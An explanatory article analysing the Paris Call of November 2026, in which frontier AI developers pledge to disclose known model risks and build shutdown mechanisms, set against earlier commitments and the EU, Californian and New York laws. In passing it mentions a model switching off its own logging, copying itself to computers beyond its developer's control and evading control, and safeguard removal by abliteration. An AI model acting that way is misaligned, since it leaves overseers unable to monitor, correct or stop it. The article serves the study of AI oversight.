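# The Paris Call's Pledges on Disclosing AI Risks and Interrupting Models

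## The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 and who signed it

In the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration of 9 November 2026, developers of frontier AI models commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also commit to set up mechanisms to shut down the model operations they control, including during training and internal use. The best-known companies that signed are Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. A group of governments also signed.

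A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability. The Call uses the term throughout without defining it. Much of what developers of such models already tell the public appears in safety frameworks and system cards. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tests for, what safeguards it applies and when it would hold a model back. A system card is published with a particular model and describes that model's abilities, limits, test results and safeguards. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (the weights) anyone can download and run. Its developer cannot switch off the copies, so the shutdown pledge, which concerns operations "within their control", covers much less of what happens to such a model after release.

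The Call is separate from the "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence", which dozens of countries backed, with China's support, at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign that earlier statement, as DW (2025) reported. The Dutch government published the November 2026 text under the title "Paris Declaration", while France and Canada call it the Paris Call.

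### The meeting at the Élysée

French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting at the Élysée Palace. He had invited practitioners, researchers and people from industry as "Global Tech Thinkers", according to Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). Heads of state and government also took part, and Macron put the total at about 50 people, in Paris and by video. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, names among them OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, Microsoft's president Brad Smith and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

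The Paris Peace Forum, a yearly conference on international cooperation, opened the same Monday, with AI as one of its main topics. The declaration seems to be linked to the forum mostly by timing, since it came out of the Élysée meeting and its text contains no reference to the forum.

The Call came amid growing worry among politicians and companies, which Scott (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, links to AI agents that had tried, sometimes successfully, to hack businesses and governments. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, who joined online, also spoke of cyberattacks and of loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. She said that Japan wants to host an AI summit soon, as Jiji Press reported in *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted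 Meeting* (2026). The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the expertise of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. According to 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), he promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when the UK chairs the G20 in 2027. A Japanese summit and the G20 would be obvious places for governments to try to turn the Call into something firmer.

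Afterwards Macron wrote on X that he had obtained commitments from everyone on three priorities. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* lists them in English as independent and public assessment of the risks of the most advanced models, better sharing of alerts after a serious incident, and accountability for developers. "Everyone" does not mean that every participant's country signed, since Bessent took part in the meeting but the United States did not sign.

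### The three parts of the declaration

Macron's priorities closely match the three parts of the text, which follow a preamble on shared aims and earlier international efforts. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) contains the full wording.

In the first part, policy makers, researchers and developers commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They single out dangerous misuse, including in cyberattacks and in the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear domains, and models that act with growing autonomy or are misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardized format and to create a public repository, which could hold benchmarking tools, risk assessments, stress-test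 results and protocols for red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses). Much of the wording is tentative ("would", "could"), and the text sets no deadline for the framework or the repository. Until a common format exists, each developer decides for itself how to disclose a risk, and anyone comparing two companies has to reconcile their different formats.

The second part sets out each actor's responsibility according to its role and contains both pledges. All signatories commit to ensure strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognize, with oversight by those authorities and evaluation by independent third parties. Policy makers recognize that the law needs to make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. Besides pledging disclosure and shutdown mechanisms, developers promise to support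 outside evaluation of their models where that is appropriate and proportionate to the risk. They also commit to work on a clear governance structure with independent oversight, and they recognize the importance of real-time monitoring and of reporting lines that protect their own researchers.

The text is softer on open-weight models. Developers "acknowledge" the risk that people remove or bypass a model's safeguards, for instance by abliteration, which alters a model's internals so that it stops refusing harmful requests. They also acknowledge the importance of addressing that risk while preserving the benefits of open-weight development, but they don't commit to any particular measure against it.

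The third part covers information sharing and early warning. The signatories want rapid alert systems that build on existing arrangements for cybersecurity incidents. They see value in classifying incidents consistently and in sharing timely information about "serious cyber and AI control incidents" among companies and governments. They agree only to explore whether a permanent mechanism would help. Policy makers also commit to offer confidential channels for whistleblowers, including employees, who have reasonable grounds for concern about systemic risks. Outsiders trying to learn whether a company kept a known risk secret may depend more on this part than on the second, because incident reports and whistleblowers are two of the few ways they could find out.

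The firms committed to having a mechanism for interrupting their models, but the declaration doesn't list cases in which a developer must use it. News reports have sometimes made the promises sound firmer than they are. Scott, for example, writes that the firms committed to shutting down their systems when things go awry.

### Two official lists of signatories

Canada and the Netherlands each published the declaration with a list of signatories, and the two lists differ. The Canadian list is in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November. The Netherlands published its list on 10 November.

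| | Prime Minister of Canada, 9 November | Government of the Netherlands, 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Netherlands, Norway | The same six, plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom |
| Companies | Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Synthesia, Sakana AI | The same, without Sakana AI |
| Civil society | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri | None |

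According to the Canadian page, the statement remains open to new endorsements and "is being updated". This is the only official indication of why the lists differ. Later endorsements probably account for the three extra governments, though the Dutch list gives 9 November as the date of signature for all nine.

Japan's signature is in doubt. On 11 November, a day after the Dutch list came out, Ziegler (2026), in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*, reported that Takaichi had not signed the final document. Neither the Jiji Press report on her remarks nor Downing Street's account of Burnham's mentions a signature, but both appeared before the Dutch list, so the omission is weak evidence. A signatory government's own publication should count for more than a news report, and Ziegler may have relied on the earlier list, which omitted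 Japan. Still, it would be safer to have Tokyo's confirmation before describing Japan as a signatory without qualification.

The note about new endorsements does not explain why Sakana AI disappeared from the company list, because new endorsements should only add names. The company may have withdrawn, or Canada may have listed it too early. The omission may also be a mistake, since Sakana AI is the only Japanese company involved and it disappeared just as Japan appeared among the governments. These explanations are all guesses. For judging compliance, it is sensible to treat the nine companies on both lists as signatories and Sakana AI as unconfirmed.

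The absence of the civil society bodies from the Dutch list matters less, since neither pledge is addressed to them. LawZero is computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's AI safety organisation, and Ifri is a French institute for international relations. Stanciuc describes LawZero as one of the research groups supporting the declaration, and perhaps all four bodies are best understood this way.

The text also differs slightly between versions. In the Canadian version, the signatories call for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add "verification" to that list. The addition is in the preamble and creates no new duty, but it gives some support to the argument that the signatories expected outsiders to be able to check their promises. Since France hosted the signing, the Élysée's version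 is the natural one to cite.

Among the companies that signed, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft are American. Mistral is French, Cohere Canadian, Black Forest Labs German, Domyn Italian and Synthesia British. Sierra Leone Times' *Europe pushes AI sovereignty as G7 hosts tech leaders*, a report on a June 2026 meeting in France between the G7 and AI executives, also names these five smaller firms and Sakana AI. The Call mentions this meeting, held amid European worry about dependence on American technology, as part of its groundwork. The company list may therefore owe as much to French diplomacy over the summer as to any judgement about who builds the most dangerous models. Synthesia is known for AI-generated video and Black Forest Labs for image models, while Hugging Face mainly runs a platform where others share their models. It is not obvious that any of the three develops frontier models,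 and the two pledges apply only to companies that do.

### Who did not sign

The United States, China, Google and Meta are absent, as Scott and Stanciuc both point out. Neither list includes xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, any Chinese developer, or the European Union as a body. None of them had joined by 10 November, the date of the Dutch list. The Call remains open to new endorsements, so anyone relying on an absence should check the Élysée's page first.

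Google's absence is perhaps the most striking among the companies, because Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, was among the executives at the June meeting with the G7. Since Google, Meta and xAI did not sign, nobody can hold them to these two pledges, and any complaint about their conduct has to rest on some other promise or on the law. Not signing does not show that a company discloses less or has weaker means of stopping its models.

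### Legal status

The Call is a political declaration and is not legally binding. The Dutch government files it as a "diplomatic statement", and the Élysée issued it as a press release. A treaty is normally an agreement between states, whereas half of the signatories on the Dutch list are companies. Unlike a treaty, the Call has no ratification process, no deadline for either pledge, no body to receive complaints and no penalty for a company that falls short, which is why the French safety group CeSIA has complained that it lacks enforcement power.

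National standards could still give the Call some legal force. In the second part, signatories promise strict compliance with standards that national authorities set or recognize, so the commitment is about as strong as those standards are in a given country. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft are based in the United States, which has not endorsed the Call. Germany and Italy, home to Black Forest Labs and Domyn, are not on the lists either, although EU law applies to both companies regardless. France and Canada both signed, so each has promised, at least politically, to oversee a developer based there, Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada.

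## What the two pledges say and leave open

Both pledges are in one paragraph of the Call, under the words "Developers of frontier models". They take up two sentences and about sixty words in the full English text that the Government of the Netherlands published. The Call has no glossary and designates nobody to settle what its words mean, so anyone who wants to hold a company to the pledges has to work from their wording and the clauses around them.

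### What developers promise to disclose

In the short disclosure pledge, developers "commit to disclose model capabilities, limitations, and known risks", with no "where appropriate" and no exception for trade secrets. The same sentence qualifies its pledge on outside testing twice. Developers will support "qualified independent evaluators" only where this is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". "Support" is also vague. It could mean anything from answering a testing team's emails to giving the team weeks of access to a model with its safeguards switched off.

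Stanciuc sums up the companies' promises as "shutdown switches and outside testing", which overstates what they promised on testing. A company that gives outsiders no access to a model can say that testing was not appropriate in this case, or that it has no existing arrangement with the people who asked. It would be hard to prove the company wrong from the sentence on testing alone. A company that doesn't disclose a risk it knows about has no similar defense.

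The disclosure pledge is best read as having no qualifier, though a company's lawyer could make a weak argument that it has one. The closing words about existing practices follow a comma, so they could be read as covering the whole sentence, including disclosure. The sentence has also already limited outside evaluation to cases where it is appropriate, so a second "as appropriate" is redundant unless it applies to something else. But diplomatic texts are often redundant, and "arrangements" fits testing agreements much better than it fits telling people about risks. The lawyer's reading would also let a company keep the pledge by disclosing whatever it disclosed before, which would leave the pledge with little apparent purpose.

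A capability is something a model can do, such as finding unknown flaws in software. The risk it poses also depends on the safeguards and on who can use the model. Even if a company honestly believes that its safeguards leave no serious risk, it has still promised to disclose the capability. "Limitations" most naturally means the tasks at which a model fails or is unreliable. The word might also cover weak safeguards, such as refusals that a patient user can get around, but a company that knows of such a weakness knows of a risk anyway.

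The Call does not define "known". A sensible working definition is that a developer knows of a risk when it already has evidence of it, from its own tests, outside tests or incidents. Some cases would still be doubtful, such as when one engineer sees a model switch off its own logging once and cannot reproduce it. A company that waits for certainty could wait for months, and it makes little sense to require certainty about a risk, which may never materialize. One fairly safe test is whether the developer acted on the evidence, because a developer that added a safeguard or delayed a release because of a risk can hardly claim not to have known about it.

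A worse problem is that the word gives companies a reason not to look for risks, since a developer that runs few tests knows of few risks and has little to disclose. Later in the same paragraph, developers recognize the importance of "rigorous internal red-teaming" and of monitoring "emergent capabilities", meaning abilities that appear in a model without being planned, but this is weaker than committing to do either. Still, it would be awkward for a signatory to claim ignorance of a risk that ordinary testing would have found, especially in the areas that the signatories singled out for their common framework.

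### To whom, when and in what detail

The pledge to disclose risks does not say who should be told. Read literally, it would allow a company to tell only a government agency, or only its business customers under a confidentiality agreement. But the Call's part on early warning already covers information passed between companies and governments, so a disclosure pledge limited to confidential briefings would largely repeat it. The signatories also call for quick results in transparency in the preamble, and elsewhere agree to publish "the non-sensitive findings of our evaluations". The public is therefore probably the intended audience, at least for the fact that a risk exists and how serious it is.

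Companies are likely to rely on the limit to "non-sensitive" findings. It most obviously protects details that would help an attacker, such as the exact prompts that got a model to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous. It might also protect commercial secrets, and in most cases the developer will decide what is sensitive. But the limit applies only to the promise to publish evaluation findings, not to the pledge to disclose known risks. A company can withhold the prompts and still tell people that its model gave dangerous instructions under testing.

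The disclosure pledge has no deadline. For a model that the public can use, the natural time to disclose is at release, when people start to rely on the model and to be exposed to it. But evidence often arrives later, from users or outside researchers, and a company may pass it on after a day or after a year. The signatories recognize the value of "timely information" about serious incidents, but that applies only once something has gone wrong or is about to. A company that found a serious risk in March and disclosed it in December, after replacing the model, would have kept to the letter of the pledge, but nobody could have used the information to protect themselves.

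The pledge also does not require any particular level of detail. Suppose that a company's testers find that its model can break into most of the small-business networks they try it on, and the company publishes only one sentence about "improved performance on cybersecurity tasks". That sentence vaguely mentions the capability, but an outsider could not infer the danger from it. Because the pledge lists risks separately from capabilities, the company has arguably fallen short even on a lenient reading. A fair minimum might be that an informed outsider can tell from the disclosure what could go wrong and how bad the company thinks it would be. This is only a suggestion, and the standardized format that the signatories plan for evaluation findings could eventually replace it with a firmer standard.

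### Models that the public cannot use

It is unclear whether the disclosure pledge covers models that a company has not released. The interruption pledge expressly covers "training and internal use", where internal use means use by the developer's own staff and systems before or without public release. The disclosure pledge has no such wording.

A company could reasonably argue that the disclosure pledge doesn't cover unreleased models. The drafters clearly had such models in mind when they wrote the next sentence, so they would have mentioned them in the pledge if they had wanted it to cover them. But the pledge doesn't limit "model capabilities" to released models. The signatories are also worried about models acting with growing autonomy, a danger that begins when somebody first runs the model, which may be long before a customer sees it. They also commit to comply with safety standards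 "across the model lifecycle", which includes training.

Neither argument is decisive. It would be unreasonable to expect a public notice about every experimental model, since many never leave the laboratory and turn out worse than the model before. A sensible rule might be that disclosure begins once a model is used for real work inside the company or shows a risk that could affect people outside it. But a signatory could reject this rule without contradicting the text. It is a little odd that a signatory may not have to tell anyone about the existence of an unreleased model that it must be able to shut down.

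### What counts as a fail-safe mechanism

In the second sentence, developers "commit to implement fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control". A company has not yet implemented such a mechanism if it has written a policy on emergency shutdowns but has not built the tools or given anyone the authority to use them.

"Fail-safe" is harder to interpret. Engineers call a device fail-safe if it goes into a safe state when something breaks. A train's air brakes are a standard example. Air pressure in the pipe keeps them released, so a burst pipe stops the train. By analogy, a fail-safe mechanism for an AI model would stop the model automatically if, say, the software monitoring it crashed. A red button does not qualify, because somebody has to press it.

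In everyday English, though, people call almost any emergency stop a fail-safe. The bracketed examples, "restrictions, pauses or shutdowns", fit this everyday meaning at least as well, since a person could decide to do any of them. So a company with a purely manual switch can reasonably claim to have kept the pledge. Its claim would be stronger if the model also stopped by default when monitoring failed, and it is worth asking a signatory whether its model does. The term "interruption mechanism" avoids the ambiguity because it covers any technical or organisational means of restricting, pausing or shutting down a model.

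It is also puzzling that the bracketed examples include restriction as a mechanism "to shut down model operations", since a restriction might block some users or cut off the model's internet access while the model keeps running. A company that could only restrict its models might point to the word "or" and claim that any one of the three is enough. That reading would override the main clause, which is about shutting down. It seems more natural to read the pledge as requiring the ability to stop a model completely, with milder steps for cases where those are enough. The milder steps help safety because people hesitate to shut down a service that millions depend on, and they may act sooner if they can do something less drastic first.

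Under the pledge, a developer must be able to shut down a model's "operations", meaning its running. The pledge does not oblige anyone to delete the model's weights or withdraw it permanently. It also sets no conditions for restarting the model, so a company could stop it in the evening and restart it the next morning without finding out what went wrong.

### How far a developer's control reaches

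The words "within their control" limit the interruption pledge. A developer clearly controls training runs on its own computers, its staff's use of a model, and the services through which it sells access. The pledge does not reach stolen copies of a model or copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded, because these are outside the developer's control.

The text does not settle the cases between these. When a cloud company hosts a model for the developer, their contract determines whether the developer can stop the model there. If both firms can stop it, the operation seems to be within the control of each. If the developer has signed away the right to cut off a customer, it might claim that the customer's use is beyond its control, even though it gave up that control by choice. The pledge does not oblige a developer to keep operations within its control. This applies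 especially to the release of open weights, which the signatories treat as worth preserving.

A model that has copied itself to computers the developer does not run is even more troubling. On a literal reading, the pledge no longer covers that copy, although this is the kind of loss of control that worries the signatories. The pledge can help only before the copying happens. Its explicit mention of training and internal use is therefore important, because the developer normally still controls every copy at those stages. This also means that a developer of open-weight models, such as Mistral, has no excuse for lacking an interruption mechanism before release, since until then it is in the same position as a company that keeps its weights private.

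### No trigger, speed, test or outside order

The declaration does not list any cases in which a developer must interrupt a model. As Stanciuc points out, it also sets no shared risk limits, so no common level of danger would require a company to stop. A developer that let a model keep running despite alarming behavior might be breaking its own safety framework or some country's law, but it would not be breaking this pledge as long as it could have stopped the model.

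The pledge also doesn't specify how quickly a model must be stopped, and "shut down" covers cases that need very different speeds. A mechanism that takes three days could be adequate for a training run in which researchers have noticed a worrying trend, but it would be close to useless against an AI agent that is breaking into other companies' computers.

The pledge also does not require a company to test the mechanism, let outsiders see it work, or report when it has used it. This may be the most serious gap for a reader who wants to judge compliance. A company with a written procedure, the necessary tools and two engineers on call can fairly say that it has implemented a mechanism, even if it has never rehearsed a shutdown and possibly does not know whether the mechanism would work. The word "fail-safe" gives a critic some help, but only after a failure, when the critic can argue that the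 mechanism was not fail-safe.

The pledge leaves the decision to interrupt a model with the developer. It gives no outside authority the power to order an interruption, and it does not specify who inside the company should hold that power. Developers do commit to working on a governance structure with "defined responsibilities, adequate resources and independent oversight". A company that took this commitment seriously would at least write down who may stop a model and whether anyone may overrule that person.

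### How the neighbouring clauses bear on the pledges

The promise of strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognize could do the most to fill these gaps. It lacks the qualifier "where appropriate". If an authority adopted a standard that required developers to report a serious risk within 72 hours, or to rehearse a shutdown twice a year, a signatory subject to that authority would already have promised to comply. Because the promise covers standards that authorities "recognize", an authority could also adopt one that engineers or an industry body had already drafted, which is usually quicker than writing its own.

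The same clause also covers outside testing. Signatories commit to comply with the standards under official oversight and with "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation", and the clause again makes no exception for cases where a company finds evaluation inappropriate. A developer therefore has wide freedom to refuse outside testing where no recognized standard exists, but much less where one does. Until a standard exists, the two passages are in tension. A company that wants to refuse will cite the developers' paragraph with its repeated qualifications, and its critics will cite the general commitment.

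A company that signs the Call acknowledges the risk that people will remove an open-weight model's safeguards, so it can no longer claim that this risk is unknown. Arguably, any signatory that releases an open-weight frontier model should therefore disclose how easily other people can remove its safeguards and what the model can do without them, though the drafters may not have intended this consequence. The developer cannot recall copies after release, so disclosure beforehand has to partly make up for the inability to shut the model down.

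Both pledges depend on monitoring, because a company cannot disclose a risk it has failed to notice and will not stop a model in time if nobody is watching it. Developers recognize that internal governance "must mandate" continuous risk management and real-time monitoring. This "must" is part of a clause that starts with "recognize the importance", so it is closer to an opinion about good practice than to a promise.

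### Differences between the published versions

The Canadian Prime Minister's version is the only English one without the word "verification" in the preamble. Canada may have worked from a slightly earlier draft, since its page is timed 13:40 in Ottawa, about an hour before the 20:35 Paris time on the Élysée's page. But Canada updated the page that evening and still left the word out. "Verification" would be most useful to someone asking for proof that an interruption mechanism works, because the pledge itself offers so little on that subject. An argument that relies on the word is weaker against a signatory that can produce an official text without it, so that argument should not carry much weight on its own.

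The Élysée's *Appel de Paris pour la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) uses the single word "sécurité" where the English title has "safety and security". English speakers in the field usually use "safety" for harm that comes from the system itself, such as an accident or a misaligned model, and "security" for protection against attackers. "Sécurité" can cover both, so a reader who knows only the French title might think the document is about cybersecurity. The opening sentence makes the distinction clear by describing the AI that the signatories want as "sûre, sécurisée", which matches "safe, secure" in the English. The French text translates "frontier models" literally as "modèles d'IA de frontière", which is no more precise than the English term.

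The English text has no clause on which language prevails. Anyone planning to publicly accuse a company of breaking a pledge would be wise to check the French text first if the case rests on a single English expression such as "fail-safe".

Macron's French summary, which Stanciuc reproduces, is a poor guide to the wording. He wrote of assessing risks "de façon indépendante et publique" (independently and publicly), but developers promised less than that. They qualified their support for evaluators and included only non-sensitive findings. For developers, he used the verb "responsabiliser", which can mean holding people accountable or only encouraging them to act responsibly. The English text has both "responsibility and accountability", and accountability normally implies having to answer to somebody.

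### Questions to put to a signatory

"Settled" means the wording of the Call makes clear what the company must do. If a question is open, a company can give a disappointing answer without breaking either pledge, but the answer is still useful.

| Question | Settled or open | Basis in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Have you disclosed every risk of your released models for which you have evidence? | Settled: it must | The duty to disclose known risks has no qualifier, though "known" has no definition |
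| To whom do you disclose a risk, how soon and in what detail? | Open | No recipient, deadline or level of detail; the context favours the public |
| Do you disclose the risks of models that only your own staff use? | Open | Only the interruption pledge mentions training and internal use |
| Which independent evaluators have tested your models, and with what access? | Open | Support only "where appropriate", unless a recognized national standard demands more |
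| Can you shut down every model you run, including in training and internal use? | Settled: it must be able to | Express commitment to implement the mechanisms |
| Can you stop copies of your open-weight models that other people run? | Settled: it need not | These copies are not "within their control" |
| What would make you interrupt a model, who would decide, and how long would it take? | Open | No trigger, decision-maker or speed |
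| When did you last test the mechanism, and did anyone from outside see the result? | Open | No duty to test or to show proof; "verification" appears only in some versions of the preamble |
| Can a public authority order you to use it? | Open | The Call creates no such power, but national law or a recognized standard could |

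## What earlier pledges and existing laws already required

Earlier pledges and laws had already answered some of the questions that the Call leaves open, at least for the larger companies. Several signatories had promised years earlier to publish their models' capabilities and limitations, and laws in the European Union and California already required some of them to report serious risks. Requirements to be able to shut a model down are much rarer. The Call's preamble, as published by the Government of the Netherlands, credits the G7's Hiroshima process, the Seoul commitments and the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" with laying the groundwork.

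### The Hiroshima code of 2023

In October 2023, the G7 countries published the oldest of these texts, a voluntary code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. It came out of the Hiroshima process, which Japan had started during its G7 presidency that year. One of the code's eleven actions is to report publicly on a system's capabilities, limitations and areas of appropriate and inappropriate use, and the accompanying guidance recommends a transparency report for every significant new release. The code also covers testing, incidents and security, but not the ability to switch a model off.

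Companies do not formally sign the code, but since February 2025 they have been able to report how they apply it through an OECD questionnaire. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, publishes the answers. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the first to say they would take part. The answers mostly describe general practices, so they are of limited use for learning about the risks of a particular model.

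### The Seoul commitments of 2024

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA, a public archive of AI policy documents, has the full text under *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Five of the nine companies on both lists of Paris Call signatories were among the sixteen: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Google, Meta and xAI did not join the Paris Call, but they signed in Seoul, so critics can still hold them to a comparable promise. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

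In Seoul, the companies pledged to publicly report their models' "capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". The Paris Call seems to adapt this wording, which comes from the Hiroshima code, with two changes. It replaces the domains of use with "known risks", which is an improvement because a company can list the uses it advises against without explaining what could go wrong. It also drops the word "publicly", so a company that signed both texts and told only a government about a model's limitations would break its Seoul pledge but could perhaps argue that it had complied with the Paris Call.

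In the Seoul text, companies promised to be open about how they manage severe risks, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They would still share the withheld details with trusted bodies such as their home governments, "as appropriate". The Paris disclosure pledge contains neither this exception nor a provision for sharing withheld details with trusted bodies.

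In the Seoul commitments, each company agreed to decide at what point a model's severe risks became intolerable, and to publish these thresholds in a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. "In the extreme", the companies would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below the thresholds. A company could keep this promise by choosing not to release a model, and would not need any mechanism for stopping one that was already running. News outlets nevertheless widely reported the commitments as a promise of a "kill switch", and Yoshua Bengio welcomed the companies' "commitments to halt their models", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*.

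The five companies that signed both texts said in Seoul under what conditions they would stop, and promised in Paris to have the means of stopping. A critic can argue from both promises that a model past the company's own threshold should not stay in use, and that the company has undertaken to be able to withdraw it. The company might reply that "deploy" refers only to the moment of release. That reading seems strained, since the companies also promised to "further develop and deploy" models only if the remaining risk would stay below the threshold, but the wording does not quite rule it out. The companies also reserved the right to change their approach, presumably including the thresholds, as long as they explained the change publicly.

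Unlike the Paris Call, the Seoul text defines frontier AI. The term means general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Taken literally, this would exempt any company slightly behind the leaders, probably including most of the Paris signatories. Anyone who uses the definition to interpret the Call should read it loosely, because otherwise the two pledges would apply to perhaps two or three firms.

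### The Call for Control of September 2026

On 21 September 2026, seven weeks before the meeting at the Élysée, 22 leaders and ministers issued a short joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They called on companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess risks. These demands are much firmer than what developers accepted in Paris. But no company signed the statement, so it records only what governments want from companies.

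The leaders also wanted states to explore an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene governments when models cross capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger measures. They wrote that AI must remain under human control but did not mention shutting models down.

France, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States and China did not sign the text at launch. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* noted France's absence but cautioned that declining to sign does not mean opposing the principle. France then hosted a declaration that praises the text, so any disagreement was probably not about the basic aim. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both documents. These five governments are in the best position to press a company for independent testing, because they have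 asked for it without the qualifications that developers obtained in Paris.

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Its duties for these models took effect on 2 August 2025. Providers must give businesses that build on their models enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limitations, although the Act exempts some open-source models.

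Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). The provider must assess and reduce the model's systemic risks, protect it against theft, report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay, and test the model, including by simulated attack. The open-source exemptions do not cover these models, so Mistral cannot avoid these duties by publishing a model's weights.

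Much of the detail is in a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, and other companies have to show this in another way. The Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, included Anthropic, Cohere, Domyn, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, six of the nine Paris companies. Google signed too. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

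That chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. When a company releases one, it gives the AI Office a model report that describes the model's capabilities, the risks it has assessed, its safeguards, and its reasons for judging the remaining risk acceptable. The risk assessment must always cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Companies publish a summary only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may leave out commercially sensitive material. A company could therefore meet its obligations by giving the AI Office a thorough confidential report and publishing only a thin summary.

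The Code is stricter than the Paris Call on outside testing and reporting deadlines. Companies generally have to bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or they have looked for qualified evaluators and found none. A company must make an initial report within two days if its model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (which includes a model copying its own weights to another computer), ten days for a death, and fifteen days for most other serious harm.

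As for interruption, a company that signed the Code may go ahead with a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. If they stop being acceptable, it has to act, for example by restricting the model, withdrawing it from the market or recalling it. Under the Act, the Commission can also call for these steps and fine a company that refuses. They would not necessarily shut the model down, since one withdrawn from the European market might go on running in California. Still, a company could hardly comply without some way to cut off its customers. The Act's explicit rule about a "stop" button applies to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and not to general-purpose models as such.

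The Act mostly does not cover research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Companies that signed the Code narrowed this gap by agreeing to assess risks across a model's whole life. But a model that a company uses only internally may never come under the Act.

The Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's duties for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models itself, and fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission would fine a company for breaking the Act, not the Code, but a signatory that ignored the Code would have trouble arguing that it had complied with the Act some other way.

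### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure, and most of its duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Anthropic and OpenAI easily meet both thresholds. Microsoft has the revenue, so whether it qualifies depends on how much computing it used to train its own models. Mistral and Cohere probably earned too little in 2025 to meet the revenue threshold.

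A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about these risks. Companies may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security if published, but they must describe the kind of material they removed and why.

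This is the closest any binding law comes to the disclosure pledge, because the information goes to the public. Its scope is narrower, however, because it covers catastrophic risks, where a model could materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in damage, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by evading its developer's control. A model known to be very good at defrauding pensioners of their savings, one at a time, may not meet that definition.

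SB 53 also covers internal use, at least in part. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks that arise when they use their own models, normally every three months. The state does not publish these summaries. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, and if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

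SB 53 does not require anyone to be able to shut a model down. The interruption pledge is close to a rule in SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that nearly became law two years before the pledge. Before starting training, developers would have needed the ability to promptly carry out a "full shutdown" covering the training itself and the copies under their control. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing mainly that such rules should be federal, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

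New York's RAISE Act takes effect only on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. Large developers will have to publish documents similar to those SB 53 requires and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The amendments removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the Act contains no shutdown duty.

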